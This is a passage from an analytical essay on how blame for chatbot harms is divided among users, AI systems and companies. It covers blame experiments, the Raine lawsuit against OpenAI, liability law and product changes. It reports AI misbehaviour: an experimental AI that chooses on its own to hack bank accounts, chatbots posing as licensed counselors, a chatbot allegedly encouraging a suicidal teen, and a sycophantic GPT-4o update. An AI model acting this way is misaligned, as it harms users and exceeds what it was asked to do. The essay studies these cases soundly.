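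A company could close part of this gap without guaranteeing that every answer is right. OpenAI already promises to tell users before it makes its terms worse for them. It could also promise to warn them when it learns that its model often gives a dangerous answer to a common question, such as how to can green beans.

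## Studies of whom people blame when AI causes harm

Few people read AI companies' terms, but an on-screen warning or a company's statement after an accident might change whom they blame for harm. The ideal experiment would show such a warning or statement to only some participants, then compare how much each group blames the company for the same harm. Most researchers have instead studied how people divide blame among the user, the AI system and the company when no company has tried to influence them.

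People generally don't blame the customer. YouGov's *Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors* describes a survey of over 18,000 consumers in 17 markets. Asked who is most responsible when a chatbot gives inaccurate information, 54% chose the company using it, 26% chose its developer and 3% chose customers. But the question was about chatbots that companies provide to their customers. People may be less forgiving of someone who, like Nora, chooses a chatbot over an official guide and then skips an easy check.

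### Who chose the harmful act

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how blame depends on what the user asked for. Fifty people from the UK and the US read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame and Brown's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily. The average rating was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. Participants also thought the AI was better able than Brown to foresee the losses.

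In a second experiment, with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided. When Brown told the AI to get money by breaking into accounts, participants rated his blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. When he asked only for money, they again blamed the AI more than him. In another version, Brown only mentioned that he wanted to fund a political campaign, and the AI chose both to seek money and to steal it. Participants still rated his blame at 49.4, almost the same as when he asked for money.

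It is odd that people blamed Brown so much for a theft he had not meant to set in motion. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may assume humans keep ultimate control over AI systems. But individual ratings varied widely, and the average may be near the middle of the scale partly because some people did not know what to answer.

The results for deliberate misuse are unsurprising. A fraudster who tells an AI to clone a voice resembles Brown in the case where Brown ordered the hacking, so a usage policy that holds the fraudster responsible only puts the blame where people already put it. Nora's case is harder to classify because her goal was innocent and the chatbot supplied the dangerous method, but she carried it out herself.

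Another experiment is closer to Nora's situation because it reversed the roles. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it, participants gave him 87.1 and the AI 57.3. When the AI told him only to generate money and he decided on his own to hack the bank, they gave him 93.9 and the AI 25.9. So a person who acts on an AI's suggestion gets most of the blame, at least if he knows he is committing a crime. Nora did not know her method was unsafe, so people would presumably judge her less harshly.

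Participants also gave more blame to a human who chose to hack than to an AI that made the same choice (93.9 against 73.7). This difference may not hold in every setting. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about AI and human therapists after bad outcomes. According to Carro and Lagnado, the AI and human therapists received fairly similar blame.

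### When people learn what the developer did

Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story and showed it to 159 new participants. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking. The developer's tests had shown that the AI could plan attacks on banks, but the developer released it to beat its competitors. In the other version, Brown asked only for money, and the developer had not run tests that could have predicted the failure.

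| Story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, no developer mentioned | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored its test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User asks only for money, no developer mentioned | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
| User asks only for money, developer did too little testing | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

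Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, even when they also blamed Brown for ordering a crime. A careless company is therefore unlikely to avoid blame by pointing to a guilty user.

They also thought that the developer that ignored its test results was better able to foresee harm than the one that tested too little (80.8 against 61.7), but they did not blame it significantly more. A company would therefore avoid little blame by not looking for faults in its model. The company in Nora's case resembles the developer that ignored its test results, since its managers had seen the dangerous canning advice in tests.

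When Brown, the user, had asked only for money, people's blame for him fell from 49.7 to 36.4 if they learned about the developer. Blame for the AI fell by about 5 points, which could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that mentioning a developer reduces blame for the user but not for the AI. If so, people blame users more when a company keeps its own failures out of the news.

The evidence for this effect is fairly thin. The fall in Brown's blame only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and it was not significantly larger than the fall for the AI. The two stories also came from different experiments, and only the one without a developer said that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, which may have made him look worse. In the first experiment, which mentioned neither a campaign nor a developer, participants gave him 45. The gap between 45 and 36.4 could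 easily be chance in samples of this size.

Another possible explanation is that people blame a user less when a story contains more parties, or more detail about how the AI works, whether or not a company did anything wrong. In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado left out the developer but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave Brown only 28.2.

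### Blame that has to add up to 100%

Carro and Lagnado let people blame everyone at once, but a court that reduces compensation for a victim's fault has to divide fault into shares. This difference can change how much people blame a company. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by Minjoo Joo, some of which gave an AI a name, age, height and hobby. People who saw an AI as having a more humanlike mind blamed it more. They tended to blame the company less when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party independently.

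People do not seem to think that a company deserves less blame when its AI deserves more. They reduce the company's share when the form leaves them no other way to assign more blame to the AI. Similarly, in an experiment on gambling machines by Myles and colleagues, an article about design led people to blame the designers more without blaming gamblers less.

An American court cannot find an AI system at fault or order it to pay, because an AI system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the AI's share of the blame under this rule. They recruited 199 US adults as mock jurors and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. Under the test, a party is at fault only if it did not take reasonable care, reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm, and an observer could have foreseen the harm.

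Each juror judged two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website, and the AI deletes a neighbor's business records from the server they share. In another, an author's friend uploads an unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

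About 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so more often when the company's product had clearly contributed to the harm. They gave the AI fault in nearly 40% of judgments about the novel, but in under 10% of those about a weight-loss plan that was itself safe. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between faulting the AI and how humanlike jurors considered the AI systems they used every day, so blaming an AI does not require thinking of it as a person.

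The jurors who blamed the AI disagreed about what this meant for the company. One put 65% of the fault for the lost records on the AI and assigned no separate blame to the company, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". That reasoning overlooks the company's role in designing the AI, which it could easily have made ask before deleting files, according to the case materials. Another juror gave the AI 35% but added that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

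The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three parties. Three jurors had given the same first answer about the novel, so their second answers are easy to compare.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, company absorbs the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
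| Second answer, every share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, blame moves to victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The juror whose shares grew in proportion treated the AI as if it had never been on the list. The three remaining shares added up to 85, so dividing each by 0.85 brings the total back to 100. The juror in the last row instead gave the AI's 15 points to the victim and the user, and moved another 10 points to them from the company.

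Nguyen and colleagues call this movement blame leakage: people first blame the AI, and the blame then passes to its user or victim instead of the company. How common it is depends on the standard of comparison. If the company should absorb the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault, or 73%. If every share should grow in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. (The calculation is impossible for the other two, in which the AI had received all the fault.)

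The 27% is a better estimate of how often jurors turned against the user or the victim, because the higher figure includes jurors who merely kept the other parties' shares in proportion. There is still a reasonable argument for the higher figure. Employers generally pay for their employees' negligence, and manufacturers often pay for defects in their products, so an AI's fault should go to the company whether the AI is more like an employee or a product. One juror reasoned, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

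Even the lower figure may be too high. Every juror received the instruction about legal fault, so the study had no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers without it when asked again. Nguyen and colleagues reminded the jurors of their earlier answers, which rules out forgetting as a reason for the changes, but jurors could still have reconsidered. Some who did would have moved blame away from the company by chance.

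In all four cases, the user and the victim were different people. Nora is both, so blame shifted from the AI to either the user or the victim would fall on her. With the numbers in the table, her share of the fault would be 70%, compared with 45% if the company took on the AI's share. Comparative fault would reduce her compensation in proportion to her share.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame leakage resembles an older idea, the "moral crumple zone", which Madeleine Clare Elish set out in a 2019 paper on human-robot interaction. The term describes a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it.

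Elish was concerned with the nearest operator, such as the safety driver in the Uber crash, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that blame also reached victims who had never used the AI. They also describe how it reached them, through people who had begun by blaming the machine.

Carro and Lagnado's results only partly support Elish's crumple zone idea. Participants put substantial blame on Brown even when the AI had chosen everything, as the idea predicts. But they blamed the AI more, and when they learned that the developer had tested too little, they blamed the developer most, then the AI, then Brown. Someone may be more likely to become a crumple zone when others don't know what the company did. That can't explain the Uber case, where only the driver faced criminal liability although the company's failures were well documented. Prosecutors have to prove a crime, which may be easier against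 one inattentive driver than against a company.

Real jurors may also be less sympathetic to victims than survey respondents are. Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans's research on civil juries in business cases. The jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but they were also suspicious of people who said they had been injured.

### What users say about manipulative chatbots

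Interviews can reveal reasoning that a blame score doesn't capture. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 11 pairs of chatbot replies to 34 people, most of them young. One reply in each pair contained a "dark pattern", a design that steers people toward choices they might not otherwise make. The participants then discussed who was responsible.

Their answers depended on what the chatbot had done. When it posed as a licensed mental health counselor, 22 people held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it supplied a list of dubious academic references, 13 held the model responsible and 11 the company. Six people held the user responsible for being taken in by excessive flattery, and one participant complained of users who "just blindly trust" the system. People seem to blame the company more readily when they can imagine someone having decided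 on the behavior, as with a fake license number, than when it looks like a malfunction, as with a false reference.

This matters for warnings because the usual notice describes errors as something the AI does. Most people would see the canning advice Nora received as a malfunction, even though the company's managers knew the model gave that advice when they decided to release it.

Some participants brought up disclaimers themselves. One held both the model and the company responsible but added that "the disclaimer puts the company in a grey area". Shi and colleagues report that disclaimers made some people feel that the company was trying to deflect blame and that its accountability was less clear. This is the most direct evidence that a warning can make people hold a company less responsible, but it comes from a few remarks. People who notice an attempt to deflect blame might also blame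 the company more. The interviewers explained the manipulation to participants who had missed it, which may have led those participants to think about the designers.

Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions. A few said that companies had blamed them when they reported a problem. One had used a companion on the app Nomi.AI to work through emotions, and the companion began to behave sexually in ways the user did not want and could not stop. This participant said that when people raised such problems in user forums, the lead developer told them they "must have said it somewhere". The participant also accused the company of deleting negative posts and blocking people who asked questions in good faith. Another user said that a moderator for the companion app Replika had replied with a "wall of legalese" and suggested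 that the user had probably tried to get around the app's restrictions.

Eom and colleagues did not try to verify these accounts. The developers may sometimes have been right to blame users, since a companion's replies depend partly on what its user writes. But a company that keeps the conversations can check them for the cause before it accuses anyone. If the accounts are accurate, staff at some companies go further than the companies' terms by blaming a particular customer for a specific harm.

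The users who described these replies did not accept the blame, but many participants took on the work of preventing harm. One regularly reminded himself that he was talking to a language model, and others asked their companions for criticism because the companions flattered them by default. Eom and colleagues argue that responsibility here "runs inversely to control", since the companies control the product and the users manage the consequences. A company can therefore leave users to prevent harm even if it fails to persuade them that they are at fault.

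These users sound quite different from the regular gamblers in Marko and colleagues' survey, who mostly placed responsibility on the individual. Gamblers have heard responsible gambling messages for years, while AI companions are new, so the difference might shrink as AI warnings become familiar. It might also come from recruitment, since Eom and colleagues found participants in Reddit groups devoted to AI companions, where members discuss the companies' decisions. This would leave out users who felt ashamed and quietly deleted the app.

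### The missing experiment on warnings

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people see an AI company's warning, terms or public statement and then measured how much they blame the company. Two of the stories used in the blame experiments contain something similar, but the researchers did not vary it separately in either one.

In Carro and Lagnado's story about the developer that tested too little, Brown leaves the AI running while he buys groceries. The developer responds that it expects users to provide "continuous and attentive oversight", which might have caught the theft. Participants gave the developer 82.2 and Brown 36.4. This suggests that blaming the user does not protect a company whose negligence is already known. But everyone who read about the negligence also read the response, so the response may still have helped the developer a little.

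In Nguyen and colleagues' weight-loss case, a man asks a friend for help, and the friend gets a diet plan from an AI. The plan includes a warning that anyone with a kidney condition should consult a doctor first. The man has such a condition but ignores the warning, also fasts on his friend's advice, and ends up in the hospital. After the researchers ruled out blaming the AI, jurors gave the man 64.3% of the fault on average, although the case was written to suggest about 50%.

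The warning may have contributed to this, but every juror saw it, and the fasting caused the injury, not the AI's plan. One juror at first put all the fault on the man and noted that the AI had recommended a doctor. This juror later wondered whether the company could have trained the AI to ask about existing conditions, moved 10% of the fault to the company, and no longer seemed to think the warning was enough.

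A warning about kidney conditions is an instruction to particular people, so ignoring it is a clearer mistake than ignoring a general notice that AI makes errors. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, suggests that readers may stop noticing a standard message that appears beside every answer. The wording of a notice could also affect whom people blame. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) reports that responsibility judgments change when a sentence presents the AI as the one who acts, as "the AI can make mistakes" does, unlike "we have released a model that makes mistakes."

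A direct test would be cheap. All participants would read about Nora's illness, and a random half would also be told that there was a notice under the text box. Half of each group would also read a company statement saying that users should check answers. The researchers would collect both separate ratings and percentage shares, since Joo's results differed between the two. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, ratings of the developer had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point fall in blame for the company 80% of the time would take about 400 people in each of two groups. Carro and Lagnado had about 80 per group, so they could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

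The test should also vary whether readers learn that the managers knew about the canning advice. A warning might protect the company well if people think the error was unforeseeable, but hardly at all if they know about the test results. If so, a warning would protect a company best when the public knows little about its product.

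## User misuse as a defence in court

Blame assigned by mock jurors has no financial consequences, but a company that persuades a real court to blame the user may pay less in damages, leaving the injured person or their family to bear the difference. In the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot, OpenAI has argued that the user was to blame, but no court is known to have ruled on that argument.

### What the Raine family alleges

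Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework and gradually began to confide in it, including about his suicidal thoughts. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *Complaint* argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn users of the danger. It makes both claims under strict product liability, which concerns the condition of the product, and under negligence, which concerns whether the company took reasonable care.

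The design claim is largely about how OpenAI told its models to respond to people in distress. According to the family's later *First Amended Complaint*, the company's guidelines originally required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI adopted new guidelines requiring the chatbot to offer support and crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines argue that the old rule was a safer design and that OpenAI could have kept it, since ChatGPT still flatly refused some requests for copyrighted material.

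The family alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a flat refusal may leave a desperate person feeling more alone, but it would be harder to explain why nothing happened after its own system detected the danger.

The family also cites test results that OpenAI published in August 2025. GPT-4o had a perfect score on self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but scored 73.5% in longer conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

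The Raines' failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not mention. They say OpenAI should have told parents that a teenager could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that its safeguards could weaken. With that warning, they argue, they could have supervised Adam's use or stopped it.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025, and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of its main points, that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he started using it.

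OpenAI also argued that any harm resulted "in whole or in part" from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI accused him of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it in connection with self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also cited the clause in which users agree to use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and not to treat its output as their only source of facts.

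The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement published by Carrier Management (2025), he accused OpenAI of faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively from his chats and that the court needed the full context. It submitted the transcripts under seal. A count of 100 referrals is hard to interpret without them, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next.

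OpenAI's answer is also weak evidence that the company sincerely blames Adam. A defendant that leaves a defense out of its answer may lose the right to raise it later, so lawyers routinely plead every defense available, including some that contradict each other. But OpenAI did not have to argue that a dead teenager had broken its rules, and it can still drop that argument before trial.

The Raines' case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with 11 others and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The lawyers who asked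 for coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in all their cases, so a ruling on misuse in one could affect many families.

### When misuse defeats a claim

California courts use two tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits, and a safer feasible alternative is often the best evidence of that.

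In California, misuse is a complete defense to strict liability only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and it was the sole cause of the harm. Companies must design for foreseeable misuse, although a user's carelessness can still reduce the compensation. For example, carmakers must make cars reasonably safe in a collision, even though colliding is not an intended use of a car.

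OpenAI will probably struggle to show that Adam's use was unforeseeable. It had built a system to detect suicidal users and written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to them. It must also have expected some teenagers to sign up without asking their parents.

The argument that Adam deliberately bypassed safeguards is stronger than the argument that he broke terms of use he may never have read. Much would depend on how hard the safeguards were to bypass. If a teenager could get around one just by rephrasing a request, the family could use that as evidence of bad design.

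OpenAI's argument about other causes is separate from its terms of use. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ended everyone else's liability. California allows an exception when a defendant's negligence produced a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to commit suicide. The Raines also only have to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, so his earlier suicidal thoughts would not defeat their claim by themselves. Those thoughts could support the claim if ChatGPT made an existing danger worse.

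OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims will fail and the families will have to prove negligence.

### Whether a contract can waive a claim for injury

Whether ChatGPT is a product also affects how much protection the "sole risk" clause offers. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a buyer's waiver does not bar a product liability claim for personal injury caused by a new product. If ChatGPT is a product, the clause should therefore offer little defence against the strict liability claims.

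Waivers are more effective for services. Gyms often use them to defeat claims for ordinary negligence. California courts refuse to enforce them against claims of gross negligence or for essential services such as hospital care. An adult who signs up for a chatbot resembles a gym member more than a hospital patient, so a waiver might hold if it was clear and the user actually agreed to it.

Adam was a minor, and California law lets minors cancel most contracts, or their heirs if the minor dies. The Raines could therefore probably cancel the contract that OpenAI accuses Adam of breaking. A jury might still hear that he ignored instructions, but it would compare his conduct with that of a reasonable person of his age.

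Adam's parents never accepted OpenAI's terms on his behalf, and the wrongful death claim is their own. But in California, a valid waiver by an adult who later dies can defeat even the family's own negligence claim, because the company no longer owed that person a duty of ordinary care. The "sole risk" clause is therefore a greater threat to Zane Shamblin's parents, whose case is in the same group as the Raines'. Shamblin was 23 when he died by suicide (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025).

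The clause about not relying on output as the only source of facts fits these cases poorly, because the families mainly complain that ChatGPT encouraged a vulnerable person, not that it got a fact wrong. The clause would be a stronger defence against a claim by Nora, who relied on a mistaken canning method.

### How a share of fault becomes money

Even when a waiver fails, the user's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award, depending on the state. California uses pure comparative fault, under which even someone mostly at fault can recover some damages. Many other states deny compensation once the injured person's share of fault reaches a threshold. Under a 50% bar, for example, someone at least half at fault gets nothing. A few states, including Virginia and North Carolina, still use contributory negligence, under which almost any fault by the injured person defeats a negligence claim.

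Suppose a jury values a user's loss at $1,000,000.

| Rule | Company pays if the user is 30% at fault | Company pays if the user is 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $700,000 | $450,000 |
| 50% bar | $700,000 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Under the pure rule, each percentage point of fault costs the user $10,000. Under a 50% bar, going from 49% to 50% costs the user $510,000. Companies in states with such a bar therefore have a strong incentive to collect evidence that the user broke rules or ignored warnings, even if they expect the jury to blame them for nearly half of the harm. Blame leakage, which Nguyen and colleagues found among mock jurors, would also hurt users most in these states, because shifting a few points of fault from the AI to its user could eliminate the whole award.

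California applies comparative fault to strict product liability as well as negligence. OpenAI's phrase "in whole or in part" covers both possible results. OpenAI would pay nothing if Adam's conduct was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the harm, and would ask for reduced damages if his conduct was a partial cause.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

The first major ruling on a death linked to a chatbot went mostly against the chatbot's maker. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, in October 2024, after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed, including negligence and failure to warn. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat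 the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

At that stage of a lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the design was defective or that it caused the boy's death. No court will now decide either question in *Garcia* because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 (*How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*).

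The ruling that gave the most weight to a company's warnings came in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It reasoned partly that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, since OpenAI's terms and on-screen notices warned of errors and ChatGPT had said it couldn't open the document in question. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had any recoverable loss.

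OpenAI's warnings to the journalist helped defeat Walters's claim, even though Walters had not been the user in that conversation. The warnings mattered because defamation depends on how a reader would understand a statement, not because Walters had agreed to anything. The journalist also checked the story, found it was false and never published it. Nora believed what she read and became seriously ill, so the same reasoning would not automatically apply to her. A Georgia trial court's decision also does not bind courts elsewhere.

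Other rulings concerned procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected to a parallel case in state court. Microsoft failed to force a group of ChatGPT users into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, but their claims were about competition, and the judge dismissed the antitrust claim.

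OpenAI is also asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The gunman is to blame for the murders, but his guilt can't reduce what his victims deserve, as a user's own carelessness might, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI owed them anything.

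### Lessons from social media trials

Courts have disagreed for years about whether social media platforms are products. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts *Jacobs v. Meta*, in which a California court dismissed a design claim, with a federal ruling that let claims about particular platform features proceed. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected strict product liability but allowed the plaintiffs to argue negligence.

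In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing their platforms and failing to warn of the dangers. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had used both platforms since childhood and said she had become addicted. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, of which Meta was to pay 70% and YouTube 30%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. The companies had argued that her problems had other causes, such as her family life, and said they would appeal.

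The verdict suggests that OpenAI could win its argument that ChatGPT is a service and still lose at trial. It also shows that jurors can hold a company responsible for the design of a product the plaintiff chose to use for hours a day. But the verdict was one jury's view of one person's history, and the other lawsuits against those companies could end differently. An accusation of rule-breaking may also damage a plaintiff's case more than heavy use does.

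### Lawsuits by state governments

Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI on grounds that largely avoid the question of user fault. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated cases on October 14, 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

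Florida had filed a similar case in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) responds to OpenAI's web page for parents with a first paragraph that reads only "Not so." Oregon followed in November with a $2 billion suit. EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state alleges weak age checks and parental controls contributed to a school shooting in British Columbia.

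A state that sues over deception has to show that the company misled people. A false statement about safety is still false even if a customer broke the rules, and the state never agreed to the terms of service. OpenAI can still use its warnings as evidence that it was open about the risks. The states could answer that a disclaimer deep in a contract does not correct a reassuring message to parents.

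The states' method has worked against Meta. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in penalties for violating the state's consumer protection law, and in August Meta settled with state attorneys general. Penalties may push a company to change its product, but they usually go to the state, so an injured user can remain uncompensated even after the state wins.

### European rules from December 2026

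The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles several of these questions by statute. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers death, physical injury and medically recognized damage to psychological health.

A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person under the directive, so a "sole risk" clause or a $100 cap would have no effect on such a claim. A warning would not be enough either, because under the directive's preamble, information supplied with a defective product cannot make it safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behavior of children.

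The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These presumptions are close to Hilbert's proposal that AI companies should have to prove they took adequate care.

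Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. So a European court could consider Nora's failure to check the recipe, but not her agreement to bear all the risk.

It is less clear whether she could claim at all, because the preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a dangerous recipe is likewise only information. Nora could reply that, unlike a printed newspaper, the software generated the recipe itself, and its developer could have trained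 it differently. Courts have not yet had the chance to decide.

### State laws on chatbots

Some American states have also changed the defenses available to AI companies. Since January 2026, a California law has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law explicitly preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, so a company can still argue that the user was at fault.

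Another California law, in force since the same date, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Users can then point to a specific failure, which is easier to prove than negligence in general.

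New York also requires companion chatbots to have safety protocols, but only its attorney general can enforce this. In Utah, a company accused of breaking consumer protection law cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. None of these laws removes comparative fault in an ordinary injury case.

### Who has borne the loss so far

No known ruling has reduced or refused an injured chatbot user's compensation because the user broke the terms or ignored a warning. *Walters* comes closest, but the court found no recoverable loss, so there was none to shift onto a user. The lack of such rulings is only limited evidence that the defence does not shift losses onto users, because hardly any injury case against an AI company has reached the stage where a court would apply it.

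A misuse defence can also shift losses before a court rules on it. Suppose a family has a 60% chance of winning $1,000,000 at trial. Ignoring legal costs, its claim is worth $600,000. If its lawyers expect the jury to assign the user 30% of the fault, a win would bring $700,000 and the claim would be worth only $420,000. The family might reasonably settle for $450,000, $150,000 less than the claim would be worth without the misuse argument, and no court record would show the reason for the reduction.

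Settlements can also favor the family. A company may pay more than a claim is worth to keep its internal documents out of a trial or to avoid a ruling that others could use. In *Garcia*, the public does not know how much the company paid, whether it discounted the amount for anything the boy did, or whether the "product" ruling would have survived an appeal. Confidential settlements deprive later families of evidence about what the company knew, which matters most when the company says it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

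Most users with smaller losses will probably never reach a settlement. To win her $50,000, Nora would need experts to explain how the company trained and tested its model, and they might cost more than she could recover. In that case, she would bear the whole loss even if the "sole risk" clause was unenforceable and a jury would have put most of the fault on the company.

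## What companies changed in their products after harm

If blaming users replaces design work, companies that blame users should change their products less, or later, than other companies. Four episodes between 2024 and 2026 allow a rough check.

| Episode | First public response | Aimed at | Main design changes | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overly flattering GPT-4o update | OpenAI wrote that it "fell short" (April 29, 2025) | The product | Return to the previous version (from April 28, 2025) | Complaints from users and experts |
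| ChatGPT and users in distress | OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had missed signs of delusion, and began break reminders (August 4, 2025) | Both | Parental controls (September 29, 2025); age prediction (January 20, 2026) | The Raine lawsuit; talks with attorneys general |
| Character.AI and minors | Condolences and new safety features (October 23, 2024) | The product | Separate model for teenagers (December 2024); no open-ended chat for under-18s (November 25, 2025) | Lawsuits, news reports and regulators' questions |
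| Grok's sexualized image edits | X warned that users would face consequences (January 3, 2026) | Users | Image creation for paying subscribers only, then technical limits (January 14, 2026) | Investigations in the UK and California; blocks in other countries |

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI made its quickest change without any known pressure from a lawsuit or regulator. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), many users reported that the model had become too agreeable and even supported delusions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

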